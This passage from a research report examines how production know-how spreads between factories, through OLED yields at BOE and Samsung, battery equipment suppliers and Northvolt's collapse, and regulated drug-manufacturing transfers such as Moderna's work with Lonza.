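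2. Transistors: phone OLEDs use low-temperature polysilicon (LTPS). A laser melts a film of silicon for an instant, and it sets again as crystals that carry current well. The current through a transistor determines how bright its dot is, so uneven crystals show up as stripes or patches.
3. Evaporation: in a vacuum, hot organic material settles on the sheet through a fine metal mask, a foil with millions of tiny holes. Each colour needs its own mask. If a mask sags or sits a few microns out of place, colours land on the wrong dots across many panels at once. A blocked hole repeats the same fault on sheet after sheet.
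4. Thin-film encapsulation: water and oxygen destroy the organic material, so machines seal it under several very thin films. Moisture can creep in through a pinhole, and the dark spot it causes may appear only after the panel has passed its first tests.

The masks get harder to use as screens get sharper. Noh says in *Progress of BOE's 8.6-Generation OLED Line (B16) for IT Applications* that good yields are difficult to secure at 450 pixels per inch and above. At 450 pixels per inch, a pixel is only 56 microns wide.

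OLED yields look even worse given how small the panels are. A phone screen covers about 0.01 square metres, so by the formula used for LCDs, a 70 percent yield means about 36 fatal defects per square metre. A 65-inch LCD with the same yield has about 0.3 per square metre.

### BOE's yields on Gen 6 glass

Phone OLED lines mostly use Gen 6 glass, which measures 1.5 by 1.85 metres. BOE's first such line, B7, started very slowly. CDRinfo's *China's BOE Ready to Produce Flexible OLEDs* (2017) forecast output of about 10,000 panels a month because of low yield. The finished line could in theory make about 90 million a year.

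Most of the yield figures come from outside BOE. The analyst firms CLSA and DSCC published estimates, which appear in OLED-Info's *BOE Display* (2018) and Mertens's *CLSA updates BOE's AMOLED production plans 2019* (2019). The table also uses Gizchina's *BOE surpasses LG and becomes main supplier of Huawei Mate 20 Pro*, MacroPolo's supply-chain study *Samsung vs. BOE*, a leak about Apple's tests in iClarified, and a BOE statement in CnTechPost's *BOE says its flexible AMOLED production line yield rate is over 80* (2021).

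| Date | BOE's yield | What it covers | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2018 | over 60% | B7 | Analyst's estimate (CLSA) |
| Third quarter of 2018 | 10% | 6.39-inch phone panel | Industry estimate (Gizchina) |
| Fourth quarter of 2018 | 30% | Same panel | Industry estimate (Gizchina) |
| March 2019 | over 75%, or about 50% | B7 | Analysts' estimates (CLSA, then DSCC) |
| 2019 | 50–70% | Flexible phone panels | Outside study (MacroPolo) |
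| 2020 | about 20% | B11, BOE's second line | Press leak (iClarified) |
| March 2021 | over 80% | "Mature" products | Company statement |

These figures don't form a single curve. CLSA's 60 percent and the later 10 percent could both be right if B7 made an easy panel well but a new one badly, but the analysts may also have disagreed, as they did in March 2019.

B7's output supports the view that the plant improved quickly in late 2018. According to OLED-Info, DSCC estimated that output rose from 125,000 panels a month in the third quarter to almost a million in the fourth. If yield tripled over the same period, as the table suggests, BOE must also have put about 2.7 times as many panels into production.

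MacroPolo put Samsung's yield at 80 percent in 2019, so BOE was 10 to 30 percentage points behind. BOE's March 2021 statement suggests it had reached Samsung's 2019 level about two years later. However, the statement applied only to mature products, and Samsung had probably improved by then.

### Qualifying for the iPhone

A line's yield also depends on the customer, since one phone maker may reject panels that another would accept. An early report, PhoneArena's *Samsung may still be first with a bendable phone*, put BOE's overall yield at 70 percent but said it fell to single digits by Apple's standards.

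Apple rejected BOE twice in 2020, according to leaks in the Korean trade press. The B11 plant in Mianyang failed first, with a yield of around 20 percent. Apple began reviewing B7 in September and by October had decided that its panels fell far short. Mertens (2020) reported in *The Elec* that BOE had also failed a quality test at Samsung's phone business. The 20 percent yield may reflect Apple's standards more than B11's general condition, but B11 clearly hadn't inherited a process ready for the iPhone, even though B7 had been running for more than two years.

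BOE began supplying iPhone panels in 2021. It shipped about 40 million in 2024, according to MacRumors' *Apple Shifts iPhone OLED Orders to Samsung Amid BOE Troubles* (2026), but then ran into two problems.

Newer iPhones use LTPO, a new type of transistor layer that adds oxide transistors to the polysilicon ones. The oxide transistors leak less current, so the screen can refresh less often and save power, but the layer takes more steps to make. BOE was unable to supply 10 million LTPO panels that Apple had ordered in 2025, according to a Korean report cited in Saleem's *China's BOE Fails To Meet Apple's Exacting Standards*.

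The other problem is more surprising because BOE already knew how to make the affected panels. From November 2025, it had trouble producing screens mainly for the iPhone 15 and 16, which use the older LTPS transistors, as heise online's *BOE* reported. Apple moved orders for several million panels to Samsung, which had spare capacity. B11 had been running at roughly 70 percent of capacity before the defects appeared, according to Display Daily.

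The research firm Omdia estimates that BOE's share of iPhone panels had fallen to about 14 percent by the first quarter of 2026, from a peak of nearly 20. Samsung had 59 percent and LG Display 27 (cited in Jin, 2026, *Китайские экраны для iPhone оказались недостаточно качественными*). The estimates support the leaks about BOE's failures, which need corroboration because most come from South Korea, home of BOE's main rivals. In June, *삼성D·LGD, 애플 OLED 양산 돌입…전량 韓 디스플레이 탑재* (김, 2026) reported that the two Korean companies would supply every OLED for Apple's new products in the second half of the year.

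BOE is now trying to win orders for iPad Air panels. It has started making 11-inch panels before Apple's final approval and hopes to ship them in January 2027, according to Levytam (2026), in *BOE Starts Making OLED iPad Air Panels Ahead of Apple Approval [Report]*. If Apple refuses them, BOE may have to scrap them or find another buyer. MacRumors' *iPad Air OLED Panel Orders Could Be Split With BOE in 2027* (2026) describes a panel with a glass base, LTPS transistors and a fixed 60 Hz refresh rate, which should be easier to make than the latest iPhone screens.

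### The Gen 8.6 lines

Samsung and BOE began mass production on Gen 8.6 glass in mid-2026. Each sheet measures 2.29 by 2.62 metres, more than twice the area of a Gen 6 sheet, and suits laptop and tablet screens.

| | BOE B16, Chengdu | Samsung A6, Asan |
|---|---|---|
| Announced investment | $9.3 billion | $3.1 billion |
| Planned capacity (sheets a month) | 32,000 | 15,000, half of it in the first phase |
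| Base of the panel | Plastic or glass | Glass |
| First products | 14-inch laptop panels | 14- and 16-inch MacBook Pro panels |
| Planned mass production | Fourth quarter of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
| Actual start | 17 June 2026 | June or July 2026 |
| Latest reported yield | Below 30% (June 2026) | Above 90% (May 2026) |

BOE built B16 quickly. Construction began on 27 March 2024, and TechNode reported the planned start of mass production. The main structure was complete after 183 days, according to a BOE press release on 中华网, *BOE（京东方）中国首条第8.6代AMOLED生产线量产 开启全球高端显示新篇章* (2026). IT之家's *京东方：2026年行业内第8.6代OLED产线陆续开始量产* (2026) reported that BOE began moving in tools on 20 May 2025, four months early. BOE lit the first panel that December, five months early, and declared mass production just under 27 months after construction began, the same time its Hefei LCD fab had taken.

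BOE's progress by that date is less clear. Two weeks before the ceremony, *BOE races Samsung for Gen 8.6 OLED title despite low yield* (Wang, 2026) cited a Korean report that B16's yield was below 30 percent. BOE's press release praised the line's yield without giving a number. More than ten customers attended the ceremony, but Mertens (2026), in *BOE officially starts mass producing IT AMOLED displays*, doubted that all of them had ordered laptop panels.

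Samsung's yield rose quickly during trial production, according to Korean press leaks. SamMobile (2026) reported a yield above 70 percent in March, and *Samsung Display's 8.6-Generation OLED Yield For IT Products Surpasses 85%* (2026) reported one above 85 percent by mid-April. iClarified's *Samsung Hits 90% Yield on Panels for Apple's Upcoming OLED MacBook Pro* (2026) put it above 90 percent in May but only around 80 percent a little over a month earlier. The leaks give conflicting figures for April, but all of them put Samsung far ahead of BOE.

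If BOE's yield were 30 percent and Samsung's 90 percent, BOE would have to start three times as many panels as Samsung to get the same number of good ones. Samsung's first phase, running at full capacity, would produce the equivalent of 6,750 defect-free sheets a month. To match that, BOE would have to process at least 22,500 sheets a month and discard most of the panels.

Part of BOE's problem may be the size of the panels. A 14-inch screen has nearly six times the area of a large phone screen. If BOE made laptop panels with the defect density that gives an 80 percent yield on phones, its yield would be only about 28 percent. B16's defect density may therefore be no higher than that of BOE's older lines. Even so, reaching a 90 percent yield on the laptop panel would mean removing about 91 percent of the fatal defects.

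BOE also took on a harder task by designing B16 to make panels on both plastic and glass, whereas Samsung's line makes only glass-based ones, as Mertens (2025) explained in *BOE accelerates its 8.6-Gen IT AMOLED line*. BOE wanted the option of making phone screens at B16 but later concluded that its Gen 6 lines could make them more cheaply, according to Noh. OLED-Info's *Samsung reaches commercial-level 90% yields at its A6 8.6-Gen line* (2026) reports that Samsung started with fewer sheets and an exclusive order from Apple.

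On 14 October, DIGITIMES (2026) reported that BOE had spent about six months trying to stop glass sheets from breaking at B16. Two days later, BOE said the ramp and yield were improving as planned, according to 每日经济新闻's *京东方Ａ：第8.6代AMOLED生产线正按计划稳步推进产能爬坡和良率提升* (2026). BOE gave no figures, and said rising memory prices had weakened demand for consumer electronics. Weaker demand could slow the ramp even if BOE fixes the yield.

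### TCL CSOT's printed OLEDs

TCL CSOT is trying to avoid the metal masks. Its t8 plant in Guangzhou will print the organic materials onto Gen 8.6 glass with inkjet nozzles, which put each colour only where it belongs. A blocked nozzle or an uneven drop can spoil a row of dots.

TCL CSOT's new plant has a budget of 29.5 billion yuan for 22,500 sheets a month, about a third less per sheet of capacity than B16. The company has yet to show that it can make the panels there at a good yield. It has mass-produced printed OLEDs since November 2024, but on a smaller line in Wuhan that uses Gen 5.5 glass sheets, which have about a third of the area of those at the new plant.

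TCL CSOT says it completed t8's main structure in 151 days, which it calls an industry record. It counts from a groundbreaking on 30 November 2025, which puts completion on 30 April 2026. But TCL CSOT (2025) had earlier announced that the project "officially broke ground on October 21", and Zheng (2025), in *TCL China Star Breaks Ground on World's First Large-Scale 8.6-Gen Printed OLED*, reported on a groundbreaking ceremony that day. Counted from that date, the structure took 191 days, eight more than BOE needed for B16, so the record depends on using the later date. The October event may have been a formality, with serious work starting only in late November.

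In October 2025 TCL CSOT expected construction to last 24 months and mass production to begin in the second half of 2027.

### Time, volume or hired staff?

BOE's Gen 6 lines suggest that good tools alone don't let a follower match the leader's yields immediately. BOE bought evaporators from Canon Tokki, the Japanese company that also supplied Samsung, but its yields were much lower than Samsung's at first.

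Yields improved over time on products that stayed the same. B7 probably went from very low yields to around 80 percent on mature panels in just over three years. But Samsung was already moving on to harder products, and BOE fell behind again with LTPO and Gen 8.6. A line can also get worse at making a familiar panel, as B11 did in late 2025.

The effect of volume on yield is harder to separate from the effect of time. BOE said it shipped 10 million flexible panels in the first half of 2019, according to Counterpoint Research. iClarified's *Samsung Display Flexible OLED Shipments Surge 34.5% on Strong iPhone Sales [Report]* (2026) reported that Samsung shipped 120 million for phones in the first half of 2026. More panels give engineers more chances to find rare faults, but better yield also brings in more orders, so high volume is partly a result of skill. Samsung reached 90 percent yield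 at A6 before mass production began, so it can't have learned much from volume on that line. Most of its advantage probably came from its older lines and its choice of a simpler product.

The evidence on hired staff is very thin. An anonymous blog post, nox-appandroid's *BOE surpasses LG as main supplier of* (2019), credited engineers recruited from South Korea with helping BOE reach a million panels a month in late 2018. The post's figure for the previous quarter is about 30,000 a month, far below DSCC's 125,000. B7 was also a year old by late 2018 and might have improved without the recruits. Experienced engineers could well have saved BOE some trial and error, but the company still failed Apple's tests two years later.

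## Equipment suppliers as carriers of process knowledge

Most battery and display makers buy their machines from specialist suppliers, so a company with enough money can buy part of the knowledge behind a working factory. It has to learn the rest itself, which can take years. BOE, for example, bought evaporators from Canon Tokki and so didn't have to invent a way to deposit organic films in a vacuum, but the machines didn't raise its yields to Samsung's level.

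### What comes with a machine

A winding machine for battery cells comes with starting settings, a crew to install it and training for the operators. Much of the work happens after delivery. One Chinese maker of stacking and winding machines takes three to six months to design a machine, buy the parts, assemble it and test it at its own factory. It then takes at least six more months to install the machine and pass the customer's final test.

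The customer tests the machine twice. The factory acceptance test runs it on the customer's own materials at the supplier's plant. After delivery, the supplier's technicians connect and adjust the machine, and the site acceptance test checks whether it performs as the contract requires. Even then, customers may hold back part of the price. Customers of Wuxi Lead Intelligent Equipment (Lead), a large Chinese supplier, typically keep ten percent for a year in case of quality problems, according to its *Announcement of Annual Results for the Year Ended December 31, 2025*.

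Suppliers also learn from each customer. Before designing new equipment, Lead's engineers inspect the customer's production to understand the process. Afterwards they record what went wrong and how they fixed it, for use in later projects. A new battery maker can therefore benefit from other makers' earlier mistakes.

But a supplier mainly knows its own machines, while the plant's operator has to know how the steps affect one another. For example, pressing an electrode harder packs more energy into the cell but leaves less room for the electrolyte to soak in. The press and the filling machine can both pass their acceptance tests and still produce cells with dry patches, because nobody tested the filling machine with electrodes pressed that hard. The best remedy might be to change the slurry, which neither supplier controls.

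### Lead and the turnkey line

A turnkey supplier sells a complete production line, which makes one company responsible for getting the machines to work together. Lead Intelligent sells battery lines this way, supplying the machines for every stage from mixing to formation, as well as the software that connects them. The company put its share of the world market for lithium-ion battery equipment at 22.4 percent in 2024 (Lead Intelligent, 2025). Its customers include CATL, Tesla, LG and SK.

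Lead Intelligent sold 9.5 billion yuan of battery equipment in 2025, about two thirds of its total revenue. It builds to order and has to redesign much of the equipment for each customer, though it is trying to use more standard components. Some orders cover only part of a line, such as a contract it signed in April 2025 for the end-of-line equipment at battery maker FAAM's 8 GWh plant in Italy, according to the company's *LEAD Launches High-Speed Dry Coating Line* (2025).

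Lead's accounts suggest that customers take roughly a year, on average, to accept a machine after delivery. At the end of 2025, the company still counted 10.7 billion yuan of delivered goods as its own inventory, presumably because customers had not yet accepted them. That is slightly more than the cost of the equipment it booked as sold that year, which was 9.6 billion yuan.

Lead's prepayments are further evidence that a company ordering a turnkey line should probably expect to wait well over a year before it has accepted every machine. Customers had paid Lead 11.6 billion yuan in advance by the end of 2024, and more than a third of that had still not been recognized as revenue a year later. By then total prepayments had grown to 12.9 billion yuan. These figures include solar and logistics equipment, and some customers may have delayed acceptance because they didn't need the capacity yet.

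### Northvolt

Northvolt bought equipment from established Asian suppliers and still could not ramp up production. Its main plant, at Skellefteå in northern Sweden, had a planned capacity of 16 GWh a year but never got beyond 1 GWh, according to Benchmark Mineral Intelligence's *What does Northvolt's bankruptcy mean for Europe's battery ambitions?* *How Knowledge Gaps Can Lead to Corporate Failures Like Northvolt* (Hausmann, 2025) cites a Financial Times investigation that put output at less than one percent of intended capacity. The two figures may cover different periods, but even the higher one is only about six percent of planned capacity. Northvolt filed for bankruptcy protection in the United States in November 2024 and for bankruptcy in Sweden in March 2025 (Fortune, 2025).

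Hausmann blames Northvolt's problems on the difficulty of combining its suppliers' work. Northvolt used Lead, the Japanese company Marubeni and several Korean firms. Their staff and machines had never worked together, and the staff didn't share a language. A battery maker copying its own plant might also use several suppliers, but it would already know which settings let their machines work together. Northvolt had no working plant of this size to learn from.

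Northvolt also seems to have wasted some of the help it paid for. KrASIA's *Northvolt's fall* reports that a supplier in Wuxi, presumably Lead, sent hundreds of workers to Europe. An unnamed source says that a line ordered in 2019 was switched on once and then left in a warehouse until 2022 because there were no raw materials for it. An installation crew can't tune a battery line without material to run through it. This is the suppliers' account, and they have an interest in blaming the customer.

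Other explanations for Northvolt's failure have less to do with equipment. Chinese industry insiders told Caixin Global (*What Northvolt's Collapse Means for Chinese Battery Makers*, 2024) that the company had set unrealistic deadlines and worked on sodium-ion batteries before it had mastered ordinary nickel-based ones. Northvolt's bankruptcy filing mentioned a shortage of skilled local workers. A critic quoted in Fortune's *What can Northvolt's failure can teach us about Europe's competitive future* (2025) said the company kept expanding before it understood how much it could produce. Latitude Media's *What Northvolt's bankruptcy means for Europe's battery ambitions* argues that the trouble came from the company's venture-capital funding, a deeper problem than any mistakes with equipment.

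Poor integration and inexperienced staff are more convincing reasons why Northvolt's first plant made so few cells. Venture capital doesn't explain that, though it may explain why the company hurried to build more plants. Northvolt had so many problems at once that it is a poor guide to how a more patient newcomer would do with the same machines.

### The Georgia raid

On 4 September 2025, federal agents detained 475 workers, mostly South Koreans, at the battery plant that Hyundai and LG were building near Savannah, Georgia. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Opening of Georgia EV battery plant to be delayed after ICE raid* (2025) reported that the Koreans had been installing and testing specialized machinery, some of which had reached test runs.

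Hyundai's chief executive, José Muñoz, expected a delay of at least two to three months. He said most of the people who could fill the empty positions were not in the United States (Transport Topics, *Hyundai Says Battery Plant Delayed After Immigration Raid*) and that the equipment also had to come from abroad (Axios, *ICE raid will delay Hyundai's construction plans in Georgia, CEO says*, 2025). Workers at LG plants outside Georgia, including some LG owns with GM, were also asked to go home (Eckert, *Hyundai Battery Plant Faces at Least 2-3 Month Startup Delay Following Raid*, 2025).

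Before the raid, the plant was due to open in early 2026. In April 2026 Muñoz said it would open later that month, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Hyundai battery plant in Georgia set to open months after ICE raid* (2026). That schedule would make the delay one to four months, depending on what "early 2026" meant, and would fit his forecast. Many of the workers had obtained new visas and returned, and Benchmark Mineral Intelligence's *Hyundai-LGES Georgia plant manages regulatory costs ahead of delayed opening* called the delays minor.

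A three-month delay could still cost about 75 million euros in lost profit, based on Fraunhofer's estimate scaled down to this plant's 30 GWh. Weak demand for electric cars would reduce that figure.

LG had been making cells in Ohio for three years by the time of the raid, but it still relied on visiting Koreans to start a new American plant. Operating a line doesn't give local staff much practice at installing one, because each line is installed only once and the specialists then move on to the next site. The delay was short because the same people could come back. If LG had needed to train replacements, it would probably have lost much more time.

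### Canon Tokki's waiting list

A supplier's production capacity can also limit how fast an industry grows. In December 2016, when phone makers were rushing to adopt OLED screens, The Japan Times (2016) reported that Canon Tokki had a near monopoly on the evaporation machines and only 343 employees. A machine could cost more than 10 billion yen, or about $85 million, and customers had to wait about two years for one. The backlog was growing even though Canon Tokki had doubled its output that year.

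The supplier could make about ten OLED evaporators a year, according to Fudzilla's *OLED machine shortage could affect iPhone 8 production* (2016). At that rate, a two-year wait implies a queue of about twenty machines. BOE took two years to go from groundbreaking to first panels at its Hefei LCD fab, so a company building an OLED fab as quickly would have had to order its evaporators before construction began.

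Canon Tokki's machines are hard to build quickly. Each one is more than 100 metres long, according to Canon. Inside, the pressure is about a ten-billionth of normal air pressure, and the organic material evaporates at around 300°C. Canon Tokki explains that a quartz sensor measures how fast the material settles so that the machine can keep the rate constant.

Canon Tokki held a position in OLED manufacturing rather like that of the Dutch company ASML in advanced chipmaking. Its machine can control the thickness of each film very well, but the panel maker still has to choose the materials and keep the metal masks aligned with the transistors underneath. The waiting list for the machine therefore affected when a company could start making OLEDs more than how soon it could make them well.

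The shortage was at its worst a decade ago, so the two-year wait may no longer apply. Canon Tokki is still important, though. In February 2024, DIGITIMES's *News tagged Canon Tokki* listed a report that Samsung was working with the company on the new Gen 8.6 line.

### Leaks and lawsuits

A supplier that works for several competitors can carry one customer's secrets to another. In 2018, South Korean prosecutors charged people at Toptec, a Korean equipment maker, with leaking Samsung Display's technology for bonding flexible OLED panels to curved glass. Toptec had built bonding machines for Samsung, and prosecutors said it had sold similar ones to Chinese customers. A trial court acquitted the defendants, but an appeal court reversed the verdict. In 2023, the Supreme Court upheld a three-year prison sentence for Toptec's former chief executive.

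The limits of a supplier's legitimate experience can be hard to define. Lead's engineers are supposed to use what they learned at one battery plant when they design machines for the next, and customers benefit from that. Much depends on whether the engineers pass on general experience or a particular customer's design.

Samsung Display also pursued BOE directly at the US International Trade Commission (ITC), which can ban imports. It filed a patent complaint in December 2022 and a trade-secret complaint in October 2023, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Display Puts End to 3-Year 'OLED Technology Dispute' with China's BOE*. The ITC found no violation in the patent case in March 2025. In July 2025, a preliminary ruling in the trade-secret case went against BOE and proposed banning its OLED panels from the United States for 14 years and eight months.

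The ban never took effect because the companies settled in November 2025, while the ITC was still reviewing the ruling. The U.S. International Trade Commission's *Notice of a Commission Determination to Grant a Joint Motion to Terminate* (2026) formally ended the case. Bloomberg Law's *Samsung, BOE Settle OLED Technology Patent, Trade Secret Dispute* (2025) says the terms are confidential, but OLED-Info's *Samsung Display and BOE ended their long OLED IP battle* reports that BOE agreed to pay royalties. It also says the ban would not have covered finished devices such as iPhones, so BOE could have kept its most valuable American business even if it had lost.

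Because of the settlement, there is no final decision on whether BOE took Samsung's secrets. If the preliminary ruling was right, BOE wanted knowledge it couldn't get from its equipment suppliers. Its later trouble with iPhone panels suggests that Samsung's secrets, if BOE had them, were not enough either.

### China's controls on battery equipment

Governments can also restrict this knowledge. On 9 October 2025, China announced export controls on advanced lithium-ion batteries, some of their materials and the equipment for making them. SMM's *China implements export controls on lithium batteries and key materials* (2025) lists winding, stacking, filling, hot-pressing and formation machines, along with technology for cells that store at least 300 watt-hours per kilogram. Exporters would have needed a licence, which the commerce ministry could refuse, according to Benchmark Mineral Intelligence's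 *China extends export controls to lithium ion batteries and battery materials*. China already controlled exports of some other battery technology, including LFP cathode technology.

The new controls were due to start on 8 November 2025, but China suspended them the day before, as part of a trade truce with the United States. The suspension was to last until 10 November 2026, according to HSF Kramer's *China suspends export controls on lithium batteries and artificial graphite anode materials* (2025). The day before it expired, China extended it to 10 January 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). Foreign companies can therefore still buy the machines without these licences, but a company planning a plant now can't be sure that will be true when the machines are delivered.

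SMM expected the controls to slow the construction of Chinese companies' battery plants abroad too, since those plants use much of the same equipment. Buyers might rush to order before the controls start, as they did when China announced restrictions on graphite in 2023.

### How much does bought equipment help?

Some of the skill needed to run a plant can be built into a machine and sold. The best evidence that bought equipment makes factories easy to copy comes from LCDs, where CSOT built its first Gen 10.5 fab about as fast as BOE had, without access to BOE's recipes. In batteries, new automatic machines helped LG raise its yield in Poland.

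Bought equipment seems to help most when the buyer already runs a similar process. CSOT was already making LCDs on smaller glass, and LG was making batteries in Korea. Northvolt had far less experience and did much worse, even though it shared a supplier with LG and CATL. BOE had plenty of experience with LCDs but struggled with flexible OLEDs, where it had much less.

The evidence may be biased against newcomers, because Northvolt's collapse attracted far more attention than a small company would for buying a Chinese line and ramping up without trouble. A fair comparison would need yields from many plants with the same equipment, including some run by beginners. Lead and its competitors probably have much of this information from installing and servicing the lines, but they have little reason to publish it.

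## Regulated transfer of drug production between sites

A battery maker can sell cells from a new line once its customers accept them. A drug maker also has to convince regulators that the new plant makes the same medicine as the old one. Meeting this requirement takes time, but it has given the drug industry detailed written rules for proving that a copy works. During the COVID-19 pandemic, some companies copied production in less than half the usual time, while others lost months to contamination or poor yields.

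In the drug industry, technology transfer includes both the move from development to manufacturing and moves between sites, according to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA)'s *Q10 Pharmaceutical Quality System* (2009). Q10 comes from the ICH, an international body in which regulators and drug companies agree on common standards.

Most medicines are made in two main stages. One plant makes the drug substance, or active ingredient, and another often turns it into the drug product, such as filled vials. A company can transfer either stage without the other.

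### The steps of a transfer

The industry has no standard procedure for a transfer. Moore, Chinchilla-Olszar and colleagues (2025), in *Defining a Generic Technology Transfer Process*, write that some companies follow rigid procedures of their own, while others have vague ones that keep changing. This makes it harder for two companies to work together. The paper's contributors, who include staff of AstraZeneca, Pfizer and Lilly, offer a generic process as a starting point. Ornek (2026), in *A QbD Framework for Efficient Technology Transfer in Biologics Manufacturing*, divides a transfer to a contract manufacturer into five stages, and WHO (2022) has published guidelines of its own. Names and order vary, but most transfers include roughly these steps:

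1. Gap analysis: engineers list everything the process needs and check what the new site lacks. It may be missing a machine, cold storage or staff who have worked with living cells.
2. Equipment fit: the company adapts the process to the site's machines or buys new ones. Size matters here. A tank twice as wide and twice as tall holds eight times as much liquid but has only four times the surface, so it is harder to cool.
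3. Transfer of analytical methods: the old and new laboratories test samples of the same material. Until their results agree, nobody can tell whether an odd reading comes from the medicine or from the test.
4. Engineering batches: operators practise at full scale, and engineers adjust the settings. The company doesn't normally sell these batches.
5. Process performance qualification (PPQ): the company makes commercial batches under normal conditions to show that the process works reliably at the new site.
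6. Comparability: scientists compare the new plant's product with the old plant's.
7. Filing and inspection: the company sends its evidence to the regulator, which may inspect the plant before deciding.

Process performance qualification (PPQ) is the drug industry's main form of qualification. FDA's *Process Validation* (2011) says that the staff who will normally run the process should make the PPQ batches, using the plant's ordinary procedures. This is a tougher test than a good first month with specialists on hand, such as Ultium had at Spring Hill. The company also has to take more samples than usual and set its criteria for success in advance.

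The FDA doesn't prescribe a number of PPQ batches, and companies have traditionally made three. Three good batches are limited evidence of a reliable process, because a process that spoils one batch in five still has a 51 percent chance (0.8³) of producing three good ones in a row. The FDA therefore also expects evidence from development, and recommends continuing the extra sampling after sales begin until the company has enough data to know how much its batches vary.

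The European Medicines Agency's *Comparability of Biotechnological/Biological Products Subject to Changes in their Manufacturing Process* (2005), the European edition of ICH guideline Q5E, sets the standard for comparability. The old and new products have to be "highly similar", though not necessarily identical, and the company has to know enough about the medicine to be confident that any remaining differences won't make it less safe or effective.

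Laboratory tests are often enough to show that a drug made at the new site is comparable to the original. If they reveal a difference, the company can argue from experience that it is harmless. If the company can't rule out harm, more laboratory data are unlikely to settle the question, and it should consider animal or human studies. A small unexplained difference can therefore cause a long delay. Even a medicine that works much better than before may no longer count as comparable, though regulators may still accept it.

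### How long transfers normally take

McKinsey's *Why tech transfer may be critical to beating COVID-19* estimates that a full transfer typically takes 27 to 29 months and involves eight main steps of 20 to 30 activities each. For sterile medicines such as injectable vaccines, it gives a range of 18 to more than 30 months. McKinsey sells advice on speeding up such projects, but vaccine specialists consulted for Garguilo's *2 Years For Vaccine Tech Transfers?* (2020) broadly agreed with the figures. One recalled that five to ten years had been normal in 2010.

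Other companies give shorter times, partly because they measure different things. At Roche, the Swiss drug company, patients usually receive the medicine 18 to 21 months after a project starts, according to Zimmer in *Making the impossible possible*. Transferring the drug substance usually takes nine of those months. Moving a complex biologic (a medicine made with living cells) to AbbVie's contract manufacturing business takes 12 to 18 months, according to two AbbVie employees, Townsend and Blaszczyk, in *Reducing Time To PPQ By More Than 25%*.

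| Source | What the time covers | Usual time | Fast case |
|---|---|---|---|
| McKinsey | All steps of a transfer | 27–29 months | 8–11 months thought achievable |
| Zimmer | Project start to delivery to patients | 18–21 months | Not given |
| Zimmer | Drug substance transfer only | 9 months | 123 days |
| Townsend and Blaszczyk | Transfer of a biologic, probably up to PPQ | 12–18 months | 9 months |

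According to the AbbVie case, which is an advertisement, new data during the first PPQ campaign showed that a process change could extend the medicine's shelf life. The team made the change and ran a second campaign while it was already preparing the regulatory filings, and regulators approved both versions.

Transfers to another company take 5.8 months longer on average than transfers within the same company, according to McKinsey. The two companies have to agree on who does what, and they may be reluctant to share secrets. CATL's licensees presumably face some of the same difficulties.

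According to McKinsey, the fastest transfers in normal times took about six months, and these were responses to emergencies such as a regulator closing a plant. Companies can also carry out many transfers at once. Makers of generic drugs have moved as many as 50 products in 24 months after buying or selling plants. That averages about one transfer every two weeks, though each may still have taken a year or more.

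### Moderna and Lonza

Moderna, an American biotech company, had never sold a product before the pandemic. On 1 May 2020 it announced that Lonza, a Swiss contract manufacturer, would make the drug substance for its COVID-19 vaccine. Lonza would install three lines at Visp in Switzerland and one at Portsmouth, New Hampshire, each designed to make enough for about 100 million doses a year.

The first line at Visp began operating in December 2020, and the other two were due to follow by the end of March. Lucht (2021), who works for a Swiss industry association, says such a project would normally take at least two years. A company starting from a bare site would have needed longer than Lonza did, because the eight months don't include constructing the building. Lonza had started building its Ibex complex at Visp in 2017 as flexible space for future customers, and it had room for the lines.

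Lonza also had no mature factory to copy. Moderna's vaccine uses messenger RNA (mRNA), which carries instructions for the body's cells, and no company had mass-produced an mRNA medicine before. *Moderna has never distributed a product before* (Kresge, 2020) quotes Lonza's chairman as saying the company had to create the lines "from scratch". In November 2020 he expected fine-tuning to continue into 2021.

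Much of the time saved came from overlapping steps. Lonza ordered and installed equipment while Moderna was still testing the vaccine on volunteers. Portsmouth made its first commercial batch in November 2020, about a month before American regulators authorized the vaccine. Moderna's *3.2.P.5.4 Batch Analyses* (2025) shows similar overlap at Catalent, the contractor that filled the vials, where batches from October 2020 served both as process performance qualification (PPQ) batches and as evidence of comparability.

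This was a financial risk, because the batches and much of the equipment would have been nearly worthless if the vaccine had failed. The three lines at Visp cost about 210 million Swiss francs, with Moderna paying for two and Lonza for one. McKinsey estimated that every month saved was worth at least tens of billions of dollars to the world economy, so the investment made sense for society even if the vaccine was unlikely to succeed. Few other products are valuable enough to justify building a factory before they are known to work.

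Regulators were more flexible about when a company had to prove its manufacturing process than about what it had to prove. The FDA normally expects a company to finish process performance qualification (PPQ) before selling a drug. In rare cases, such as a shortage of an essential medicine, it allows "concurrent release", in which the company sells each batch while the study is still running. In the United States, Moderna also began selling under an emergency authorization and obtained a full licence later.

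The full review found that Lonza sometimes took two months to start investigating a deviation from its procedures, by which time it had already sent the batches to be filled (FDA, 2022). In one case, staff had mislabelled samples from five batches. These findings suggest that the quality department was struggling to keep up with production, but they don't show that any vaccine was faulty.

At the end of April 2021, Lonza and Moderna announced three more lines at Visp with the same capacity as the first three. The new lines were due to be running by early 2022 (Williams, 2021, *Lonza and Moderna Extend Covid Vaccine Collaboration*). That schedule allowed eight to eleven months, so Lonza expected the copies to take about as long as the originals, even though it could now copy working lines in the same complex.

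A shortage of staff was probably part of the reason. Lonza had hired more people in March 2021 than in any previous month, but Moderna's chief executive said it was hard to find enough qualified workers. According to unconfirmed reports, Lonza might borrow some from a Nestlé research centre. Experience with the first lines could help Lonza train new employees, but the company still had to recruit them.

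### Emergent's contaminated plant

Emergent BioSolutions, an American contract manufacturer, took on a similar job with much worse results. Its Baltimore plant made drug substance for two COVID-19 vaccines, Johnson & Johnson's and AstraZeneca's. Both vaccines are modified cold viruses grown in tanks of living cells, so a trace of one virus can multiply if it gets into the other's tank.

In early 2021, the virus used to make AstraZeneca's vaccine contaminated a batch of Johnson & Johnson's vaccine at Emergent's plant. The batch was large enough for up to 15 million doses. FDA inspectors visited in April and found dirty conditions and poorly trained staff. Emergent stopped production that month and didn't restart until the end of July. A congressional investigation in 2022 found that the plant's problems had led to the loss of almost 400 million doses' worth of vaccine.

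Emergent, like Lonza, had started production before it had permission to sell. The contaminated batch never reached the public because the FDA had not yet authorized the Baltimore plant, but the rules could not make a badly run plant useful for production.

Inspectors and customers had criticized the plant in 2020, before the contamination, so haste was not the only cause. A good gap analysis should have examined whether Emergent could keep two such similar viruses apart. The company eventually stopped making AstraZeneca's vaccine there.

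### AstraZeneca's uneven yields

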